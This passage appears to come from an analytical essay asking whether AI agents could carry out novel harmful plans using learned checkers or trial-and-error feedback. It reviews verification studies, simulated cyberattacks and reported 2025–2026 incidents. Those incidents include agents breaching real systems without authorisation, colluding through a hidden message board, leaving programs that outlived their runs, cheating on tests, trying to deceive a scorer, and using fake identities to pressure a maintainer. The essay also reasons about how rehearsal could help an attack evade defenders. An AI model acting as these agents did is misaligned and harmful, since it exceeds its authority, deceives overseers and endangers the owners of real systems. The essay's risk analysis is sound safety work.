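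The table is not enough to tell whether the verifier broke down on unfamiliar problems, because correct answers may simply have been rare among the candidates. Suppose the verifier accepted 90% of correct answers. If only 2% of the candidates were correct, accepting just 4% of the wrong ones would be enough to make 68.5% of the accepted answers wrong. If 13% were correct, it would have to accept about 30% of the wrong ones to produce the same result. To tell whether the verifier was rather good, as in the first case, or poor, as in the second, experts would also have to grade a sample of the answers it rejected.

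An agent that acts on such verdicts would do equally badly in either case. If its approved plans were wrong as often as these answers, about two in three would contain a serious error. This is the strongest evidence for the reassuring reading among these studies, but much of its force may come from how rarely hard problems are answered correctly, rather than from any unusual weakness in the checker.

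### The same kind of problem with an exact checker

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean rather than a learned checker to judge proofs. Lean is a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest, and each was written as a formal statement in Lean. For each statement, a model had 72 hours and a budget of $300 to prove it or its negation without human help.

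The checking program was built to withstand cheating. It compared the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the conjecture, rejected any extra assumptions, and reran the entire proof in a separate environment that the model could not alter. By contrast, the learned checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* accepted garbled text.

Of five models, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 conjectures, and it solved two. The other 66 attempts used up their budget without a verified proof. Because Lean rejects wrong proofs, no expert had to read through dozens of convincing but false solutions, as experts did in the Gemini project.

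In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, the same model solved three more. One was the first problem in Bloom's database, a 1931 conjecture by Erdős about the limit on how tightly a set of whole numbers can be packed if every subset has a different sum. The model disproved it. Including the extra attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, and 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

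The two projects are not a controlled comparison, because the Gemini system was older and worked through hundreds of problems, many of them obscure, whereas Bloom picked problems that had resisted serious effort. Low scores with Lean also don't measure a model's unaided judgement, since a model could fail either because it had no good idea or because it could not translate a correct argument into Lean. Translation sometimes requires rebuilding standard results that Lean's library lacks.

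An earlier project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe is a somewhat closer comparison. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean's language. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved. In another, the word "density" had several possible meanings, and the agent had settled two of them but not the third. Lean could guarantee that each proof was correct but not that the formal statement captured Erdős's question, just as VAL cannot check whether a domain file describes the real world.

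These results also count against a strong version of the reassuring argument, in which novelty alone makes a model's work fail. A model can produce original and correct work on a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, provided it can test its ideas against an exact checker. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that there is no exact checker for a catastrophic plan.

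Some of the "open" problems that AI systems have solved may have been familiar ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of Erdős problem 397, which a model solved in January 2026. It turned out to be the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems their system handled had stayed open because of obscurity, not difficulty. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of AI claims about open problems, cautions that a claimed solution may later turn out to contain an error or overlap with earlier work.

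### Learned checkers that do better

Some designs make learned checking considerably more reliable. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, replaced the question of whether a solution is right with many smaller questions. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what is established so far. Each change from one state to the next needs one justification: a known result, a calculation, or a fact stated in the problem. A language model then judges whether the justification covers everything that changed.

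This format makes hidden assumptions easier to catch. For example, dividing both sides of an equation by *a* is valid only if *a* is not zero, and a reader may overlook that a solution written in ordinary prose never shows this. In Theoria's format, "*a* is not zero" must already be in the list, or the solution must add it in a separate step with its own justification.

The system certified answers to 105 of 185 expert questions from a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, and 96 of those answers (91.4%) were right. In *Trust but Verify*, a language model's verdicts on that exam were almost uninformative, so results on hard questions depend heavily on how the checking is done. Ordinary judges that assessed each solution as a whole were about as precise as the system when they accepted the same number of answers, so the step-by-step format does not explain its high precision. Both methods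 declined to certify a large share of the questions.

The format did help in a test with deliberately corrupted proofs. Judges using it caught 94.7% of 95 corrupted proofs, while judges who read each proof as a whole caught 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, which they caught at rates of 90.6% and 62.5%. Both groups did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. Saldivar and Slivinski note that no checker of this kind can catch every misreading of the original problem, since each later step may follow correctly from the wrong starting point.

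An agent could copy this approach and act only on plans that pass a strict check. But if only one candidate plan in a hundred was good and the check missed 5% of the bad ones, roughly Theoria's rate on corrupted proofs, most accepted plans would be bad.

Another approach is to learn a checker in the form of a program. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) gave a language model examples of right and wrong answers and had it write short Python functions to tell them apart. Over 20 rounds, the system identified the functions' mistakes and revised them, ending with one to six functions per task. The finished checker follows fixed rules that people can read, but it is still a learned checker because nothing guarantees that those rules are right.

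The researchers developed the functions on GPT-4.1's answers, then tested them unchanged on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same benchmarks. They scored the functions by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. A perfect checker scores 100. The table shows results for functions written by two leading models of the time.

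| Benchmark | GPT-5.4's functions, original answers | GPT-5.4's functions, new model's answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions, original answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions, new model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 80.1 | 74.8 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 79.6 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench (using software functions) | 85.1 | 49.7 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
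| IFBench (following instructions) | 42.6 | 37.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Most scores held up fairly well, and one rose, but on ComplexFuncBench the score for GPT-5.4's functions fell from 85.1 to 49.7. Before any revision, the functions written by four of the five models had scored exactly 49.7 on these answers, which suggests that they were giving every answer the same verdict. A checker can thus do well on familiar material and become nearly useless on slightly different material, with no sign of this in its original score. Some decline was to be expected, since the researchers had selected the functions for their performance on GPT-4.1's answers. The test is also much milder than one with new kinds of problems, because only the source of the answers changed.

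### Larger and newer models

Larger models are better judges overall, but whether this weakness is shrinking depends on which error one counts. Among Chen and colleagues' three models, the larger ones judged better before any special training. Lu and colleagues also found that larger models had higher overall accuracy and rejected fewer right answers. But false acceptances did not consistently fall with size, and in some model families they rose.

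Progress on open problems is more visible. Adamczewski and Bloom found that only the newest of their five models solved any of the conjectures. It solved two of them in every attempt, six for one and four for the other. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe the second round of First Proof, which tests AI systems on research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published. Expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. These are gains in solving problems, however, and Lu and colleagues' results show that a model that gets better at solving does not necessarily get better at checking its own work.

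A falling error rate on a fixed test is also ambiguous, because newer models have usually trained on more material. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers on familiar problems and 40% on unfamiliar ones. If half of the test is unfamiliar, its overall rate is 22.5%. If a later version has seen more problems of the same kinds, so that only a tenth of the test is unfamiliar, the overall rate falls to 8.5%, even though the checker still accepts 40% of wrong answers on unfamiliar problems. The later version is more reliable for everyday use, but it is no better at checking unprecedented plans.

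The evidence does not include the false acceptance rate of a leading current model on familiar and unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion. All of these are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and the Gemini project dates from January of that year. More recently, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by one of its models after attempts on about 4,000 problems, and that about half were still unverified at release. Once mathematicians have graded the unverified ones, the share with serious errors will give a much more current estimate of how far to trust such a system on new problems, especially if we also know how OpenAI chose the 722.

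## Can feedback from the world replace a reliable checker?

A wrong step in a plan often fails as soon as an agent carries it out, whereas a wrong proof can go unnoticed for years. The pessimistic reading starts from this difference. If a robot hand is still holding block C, it can't pick up block A, even if the robot's learned checker approved the step. The robot detects that A is still on the table, puts C down and tries again. It doesn't need a sound checker, because whether an action succeeds depends on the real preconditions, including any that a programmer left out of the domain file.

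An agent that uses feedback from the world splits its plan into stages and, early on, tries one that takes few resources. It compares the result with what it expected, then revises the rest of the plan.

### How trying a step replaces checking it

In the earlier example of a 20-step plan, the agent proposes a correct next step half the time, and its learned checker accepts 90% of correct steps. Suppose the agent can also carry out each accepted step, see immediately whether it worked, and propose another if it didn't.

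| Checker | Accepted steps that are right | Chance that the whole plan is right without feedback | Average number of failed steps before success with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.0001% | 20 |
| Accepts 30% of wrong steps | 75% | 0.3% | 7 |
| Accepts 5% of wrong steps | 95% | 34% | 1 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If a share *p* of accepted steps are right, a plan of *n* steps is right with probability *pⁿ* when the agent can't test anything. If it can test each step and retry after failures, it eventually finishes, after an average of *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failures. Doubling the plan's length squares the probability of success without testing, which leaves little chance of success if *p* is low, but only doubles the average number of failures with testing. With testing, the checker's quality affects how many failures the agent goes through, but not whether it eventually succeeds.

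These illustrative figures assume that a failed step changes nothing and that the agent can keep trying. If a single failure ended the attempt, the agent's odds of success would be the same as without feedback.

### Four conditions

For feedback to do the work of a checker, it has to be fast, cheap, informative, and obtainable without ruin or exposure.

Without a checker, the agent above needs about 40 trials, counting the successful ones, so the speed of each trial matters. Forty trials take less than an hour at a minute each, but more than two years at three weeks each. Costs also add up, and an agent that can afford to run 40 commands on a computer may not be able to afford to build 40 factories.

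A combination lock shows why the feedback must be informative. If the lock has four dials with ten digits each and does nothing until the whole combination is right, a thief may have to try 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are always enough. The feedback on many plans is more like that of the first lock. A company whose product fails learns that something was wrong, but not whether it was the price, the design or the advertising.

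The last condition is that a failed attempt must not spoil later ones. Some failures destroy equipment that the agent can't replace or reveal to other people what it is doing, and repeated failures give people more chances to notice. An agent can't take back a threatening letter the way a player can take back a move in a computer game. This is the condition that dangerous plans are most likely to fail to meet, and the one that experiments with AI agents most often leave out.

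### What a perfect verdict is worth

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent would gain from knowing which of its attempts had worked. It used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. With attempts pooled from all the agents on the public leaderboard, a perfect judge could find a successful one for 98.9% of the tasks.

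No single agent could reach that figure by itself, because it draws on the work of many different systems. A fairer comparison uses five attempts per task by one model, GPT-5.5:

| How the final attempt is chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No judge (a single attempt) | 83.1% |
| Learned judge | 86.5% |
| Perfect judge | 92.1% |

The learned judge thus gained 3.4 of the 9 percentage points available. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model than the one it judged, so a current model might do better. Kwok and colleagues had already improved it in several ways. They averaged over all its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score. They also repeated each judgement and split it into three criteria. In their tests of these improvements, the judge ranked the successful attempt above a failed one about 73% to 78% of the time. Repetition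 helped only up to a point, because it averages out random variation but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

The agents in this experiment had plenty of feedback, since they saw the output of every command they ran, but they lacked a reliable verdict on the finished job. One task was to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster and still gave the same results. In a successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database, then compared its output with the new query's. In a failed attempt, the agent created a new database and never confirmed on the real one that the two queries gave the same results. Feedback therefore doesn't remove the need for judgement altogether, because an agent still has to decide what to test and what counts as success.

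A learned judge is a poor substitute for that final verdict even when it watches the work in progress. Kwok and colleagues used one to score attempts at successive stages. The correlation between the order of the scores and the order of the steps was 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones. That gap is small, though they regard it as a useful warning signal. An agent that took rising scores for real progress would often carry on with a failing plan.

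### Turning results into rules

An agent can work out general rules from the results of many actions, then use those rules to check later plans without trying them out. For example, if picking something up always fails when the hand is full and works when it is empty, an empty hand is probably a precondition.

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated household robots. Its planner uses a language model to write plans and a small exact checker, about 250 lines of code, to block illegal actions such as picking up an object before finding it. The researchers wrote the checker's rules by hand. To test whether experience could have supplied them, they ran a separate program on records of the situation, the robot's action and whether it worked. The program recovered 14 of the 16 rules in the original simulated homes and 13 of 16 in computer-generated houses that were new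 to the system. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the inferred rules scored 0.89 on data the program had not used. A set of inferred rules also worked about as well as the hand-written set.

This weakens the premise that an agent with an unprecedented plan must rely on its own learned checker. Even if nobody has written an exact checker for the situation, an agent that can experiment may be able to build a rough one. However, the job was easier in this experiment than it would be in a new situation, because Bui and colleagues had already decided which kinds of fact the checker would track, such as what the robot is holding and which containers are open. The program only had to find out which of those facts each action requires. The planner played no part in this, and the whole experiment ran in simulation.

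Revision also worked well in these simulations. When the researchers made one step fail in the middle of each task, every planning method they tested recovered every time. Their own method averaged 1.2 language model calls on new tasks, compared with 2.9 to 3.7 for methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan. They note that most agents simply retry after a failure, which hides how poor the original plans were.

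A plan can fail even when every step succeeds. On ALFWorld, the simulation accepted essentially every step of the plans, but at most 4% of the tasks ended successfully. The small models that Belcamino and colleagues trained had a similar problem on unfamiliar domains, where they wrote mostly legal steps that didn't reach the goal. Feedback here is fast and easy to get, but it contains almost no information about the agent's goal.

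### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that tests whether an agent can learn from feedback in an unfamiliar setting. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game on their first encounter with it, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

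The scoring penalizes blind trial and error. An agent's basic score on a level is

(actions a person needs / actions the agent needs)²

so an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores only 1%. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% overall. In September, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves.

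The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's system for preserving the model's reasoning between turns. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people wrongly compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier model's scores also tripled when it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. An agent thus needs to remember its feedback as well as receive it. On this test, memory seems to matter more than extra reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's system even at the lowest reasoning setting.

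With its reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. In a separate test with programming tools, Astra wrote small programs that modelled the rules of each game, searched for solutions and compared predictions with what happened. Astra did for itself much of what a separate program did for Bui and colleagues' planner.

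The Foundation's March paper argued that reasoning models can automate work only in fields they know well and where they get exact feedback on whether they are right. Astra's result is evidence against the first condition, at least for simple games, but is consistent with the second. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The Foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, although it deliberately made the private games for this one different from the public examples.

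ARC-AGI-3 meets all four conditions unusually well. The games follow fixed rules, nothing changes while the agent is thinking, some games let the agent undo a move, and nobody is trying to stop it. ARC Prize cautions that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs experiments that are closer to the plans people worry about. In one, an agent tries to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and got through 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

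With only ten runs of each version, that difference is weak evidence that the newer one is better. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before.

The agent is unlikely to have got all this right by foresight. To finish 6 runs in 10 without ever correcting a mistake, it would need to get each of the 32 steps right 98.4% of the time. AISI also found that agents got further when they could process more text, and that performance would probably keep improving beyond the highest limit it tried. Learning from failed attempts would produce this pattern, but a higher limit also allows longer reasoning.

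By December 2026, AISI had a harder test, called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network that had been through a security review and whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the Astra models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but no passwords or other credentials.

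AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and adapt to unfamiliar problems. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling this "original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen from earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and its median successful run cost $168. Among these experiments, Zero Energy is the best evidence that an agent can use feedback to work out and execute a harmful plan that nobody has given it. The individual techniques may have been familiar, so this doesn't prove that the plan was unprecedented in every sense.

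Agents in these tests got fast, informative feedback with little effort and no risk. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI says that its earlier networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A real attacker might not get a second try after a failure that sets off alerts. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Agents did break into some real systems in 2026, but we can't tell from the simulations how often an alert defender would have stopped them.

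### Slow feedback in the laboratory

Computer networks respond in milliseconds, but cells take days or weeks to grow. Laboratory results can also be hard to interpret. An experiment can fail because of the method, the materials, contamination or poor handling, and a researcher may need several more experiments to find out which.

The one randomized trial of whether language models help novices with such work found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks in the summer of 2025, 77 with language models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. Four people in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those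 differences was statistically significant.

This is only modest evidence that slow feedback protects us. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. They were advising novices, whose lack of manual skill may have mattered more than any fault in the advice. The trial didn't test a model that directs its own experiments or one that helps trained scientists.

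Automated laboratories could relax the limit by running many experiments at once. Suppose each of the 20 steps in the earlier plan needs a three-week experiment. Trying one candidate at a time without a checker takes about 120 weeks. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong steps reduces this to about 63 weeks, saving more than a year. But a laboratory that can test ten candidates for each step in parallel needs only about 60 weeks without a checker. Robots and money can therefore partly replace a good checker. They can't make the work much faster than that if each step depends on the result of the one before. Automated laboratories also need premises, supplies and usually people, which make a secret project easier to discover.

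### Inventing without experiments

Some people think a sufficiently intelligent system could do without most of these experiments. Participants in an online forum debated whether this holds for nanotechnology, meaning machines built on the scale of molecules. One imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with perfect memory but limited computing power and no useful experiments. He thought they might have a 40% chance of designing such machines correctly at the first attempt. He also thought that the same team, given all the books and a huge amount of video from 1900, could probably have invented most of what people have invented since, making up for their uncertainty by building everything much stronger than necessary.

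His opponent, who runs a company that works on nanotechnology, replied that no amount of thinking can supply missing information. If someone holds up some fingers behind his back, a billion years of thought won't reveal how many. Designing molecular machines requires an accurate and efficient model of how molecules react. Without new experiments, one can test such a model only against published results, many of which are wrong. A very large number of models might fit those results about equally well, and nobody could tell which was right. He also objected to the comparison with 1900, because we now know that aeroplanes and rockets are possible, but nobody knows whether there is a practical route to this kind of nanotechnology.

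Much of the disagreement is about how much information existing data contain. The hidden fingers are an extreme case, because nothing the guesser has seen bears on the answer. Chemistry is different, since every molecule obeys the same physical laws and a good theory can predict reactions that nobody has observed. But a correct theory can still require too much calculation to use, which is why the two also argued about computing power. Over-engineering would help with some inventions more than others. A bridge designed to carry ten times its expected load will stand even if the engineer's calculations were some way off. The equivalent is less obvious for a molecule that has to fit another one exactly.

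Neither of them had evidence from an actual attempt. The successes on Erdős's problems don't settle the question, because the model could use Lean to check each proof exactly and mathematics needs no measurements. The forum writer who thought it possible added that it mattered little in practice, because weaker AI systems would have transformed the world before anything so powerful existed. Those weaker systems could also run experiments, so the more pressing question is probably how many they would need and whether anyone would notice.

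### Plans with one irreversible step

Some plans have a step that an agent can try only once, such as a public attack or the seizure of a building. Trial and error can't correct that step, but the agent may be able to rehearse its parts.

Suppose the step works only if ten separate parts all work and then work together. Let *p* be the chance that any one part works, with the parts independent of each other, and let *q* be the chance that the combination works if every part does. The whole step then succeeds with probability

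*p*¹⁰ × *q*

If *p* is 90% and *q* is 50%, the chance of success is about 17%. If rehearsing the parts raises *p* to 99.5%, the chance rises to about 48%, but more practice on them can never take it above 50%. To do better, the agent would have to rehearse the combination itself, in a simulation or on a smaller target.

Rehearsal also gives less certainty than it may seem to. If an agent rehearses part of a plan 20 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 rehearsals without a failure. That many rehearsals are easy to run with software that finishes in seconds, but impractical for most work involving machinery or people. The calculation assumes that the real event resembles the rehearsals.

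Engineers have sometimes managed such steps at the first attempt. In 2012, NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering platform, a method nobody had used on another planet. The engineers had tested the parts on Earth and simulated the whole descent many times, but couldn't rehearse the full landing under Martian conditions. Unlike someone planning a catastrophe, they faced no opponents who might notice the plan and respond, and they could practise openly for years with thousands of people to catch their mistakes.

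An agent could come close to this with an attack on a computer system if it had an accurate copy of its target. The Zero Energy runs suggest that a current model might then find a working route in a few hours and practise it as often as needed. The copy would show how the machines respond, but not what the security staff would do or how a government would react afterwards. A small trial attack on real people would reveal some of this, but it might also lead them to change their defences, which could make the results out of date. Rehearsal therefore leaves much of the risk of failure in place when a plan's outcome depends mainly on how people respond to something they have never seen.

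## What happened when agents pursued unauthorised plans?

AI agents have now acted without permission against real computer systems and people. These incidents test the two readings under conditions that simulated networks leave out, because the systems had owners who could notice an attack and respond.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the earliest case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The human hackers chose the targets and told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests, so the plan was only partly the agent's own.

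In the other four incidents, nobody had asked for the harmful actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that kept trying to cheat on an impossible task.

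| Incident | How new was the plan? | What checked it? | What feedback did the agents get? | Did it succeed? | Who noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Mostly standard tools | Live tests and human reviewers | Responses from the targets | At a handful of about 30 targets | Anthropic |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Newly found flaws, familiar kind of attack | Live tests and other agents | Plenty on each step, little on the goal | They broke in but missed their goal | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
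| Breaches of three organisations | Less elaborate than the Hugging Face attack | Nothing that prevented the breaches | Signs that the targets were real | Yes, at all three | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Pressure on a software maintainer | New for AI agents, but people had done it | The maintainer | No approval | No | AISI |
| Impossible task | A common kind of cheating, unusually persistent | AISI's security | Failed attempts | No | AISI, through a security alert |

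### Familiar steps in new combinations

The hackers who used Claude relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools and wrote code mainly to connect those tools to the model. Anthropic considers the degree of automation new, with Claude doing 80–90% of the tactical work.

More of the attack on Hugging Face was new. OpenAI reports that its agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared store of software packages and used them to reach the internet, then found further flaws at Hugging Face. But the agents followed an overall sequence that human attackers have used many times, finding leaked credentials, using them to get in, gaining more privileges and moving from machine to machine. The cooperation between agents was more unusual, since OpenAI knows of no earlier case in which a group of AI agents attacked anyone without authorisation.

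In AISI's test, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that they also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe.

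However, people had used much the same scheme before. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux. The contributor who planted it had spent about two years gaining control of the project, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share responsibility.

These plans are a weak test of how learned checkers handle something unprecedented, because most of the steps had close precedents and the agents' worst mistakes were about their situation, such as whether a target was real or how a test would score them.

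### Errors that the targets exposed

In the espionage campaign, Claude made the kind of mistake that the reassuring reading predicts. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", such as by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presenting publicly available information as critical discoveries. The hackers had to check all its claims, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

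Some of these mistakes are easier to correct than others. A false password fails as soon as someone tries it, and Claude routinely tried stolen credentials on the systems it had found. But somebody has to judge whether other stolen information is valuable, because the target system doesn't show this. The hackers could do this quickly. In one example, after Claude had worked for one to four hours, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

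Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among about 30 targets. We can't tell whether Claude's errors protected the others, because Anthropic doesn't explain why those attempts failed or how often Claude made things up. Some targets may have had good defences, and Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts as it found them. Claude's errors did make the attack more laborious, at least with a 2025 model.

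The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human reviewers. Their test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in, and agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in the package store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

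The agents often tested one another's claims against real systems. One suggested a formula that would produce the flag for any task, and another confirmed it by extracting a real flag from its own target. When an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, a second agent reproduced the result, and hundreds then switched to the attack. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent had been mapping what it could do and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

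Sharing results also made failures less damaging to the group. One agent tried to force its software environment to restart, knowing that this might end its run, and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had begun to warn that the loss was probably permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. Agents with little of their computing budget left volunteered for similar trials, sometimes under pressure from other agents. Such a failure would have ended a lone agent's efforts, but the group lost only one member and could learn from the result. Feedback can therefore replace a checker even when some trials end the run of the agent that tries them, as long as the failures don't alert the defenders. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, all the remaining agents lost it at the same time.

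### A mistaken belief about the scorer

The agents tested individual steps but were still wrong about how they would be scored. They had the formula for the flags within hours, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

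The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. It judged that 97 had joined to get information about the scorer or direct access to it, but the investigators didn't have time to verify these classifications carefully.

The agents had good reason for their belief, since their instructions also warned that they would fail if they used another method. They couldn't easily test it, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. Some agents got round this by leaving behind small programs to message the board after their runs ended. One message showed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, but not whether a flag obtained by cheating would pass.

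About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept mistakes like their own, which may apply here. But a different model could have drawn the same conclusion from the same paper, and we can't tell how much the similarity mattered.

The agents found no general way to fool the scorer in the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, as the reassuring reading would predict. But many agents stopped running suddenly on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and might otherwise have got further. The agents' misunderstanding of the scoring also increased the harm, because most would probably have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone if they had known how it worked. An error about what the goal requires can lead an agent to take further, more damaging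 steps, whereas an error about whether a step will work tends to stop the plan.

Anthropic's three incidents also began with a mistake about the situation. The tests were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional environments, but Claude could reach real organisations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. Feedback can show an agent that it has made such a mistake, but whether it then stops depends on its aims and training, not on how well it checks its plans.

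### Plans that met resistance

AISI's incident is the clearest case of a plan that failed because it depended on another person. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software blogger Willison (2026), none of the actions achieved its aim, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

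The agents needed the maintainer's approval to get their malicious code into the project, and they didn't get it. When a program fails, an agent usually gets an error message to work from, but a person who rejects a proposal may give no useful reason and may be more suspicious of the next one. This supports the reassuring reading for plans that have to persuade people, but one maintainer's decision is weak evidence of how others would respond. In the XZ Utils case, a patient attacker gained the maintainer's trust.

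In AISI's other case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt failed, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Better self-checking can make an agent more dangerous by improving its plans, but it may also lead the agent to an unauthorised plan by helping it recognise that its assigned task is impossible. An older reasoning model, o1, often failed to notice that a planning problem had no solution. In ExploitGym, by contrast, many agents worked out that their tasks were impossible, which gave them a reason to look for ways to cheat. The agent that started the main message board reached this conclusion after about seven hours and then asked the others for help. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had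 never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

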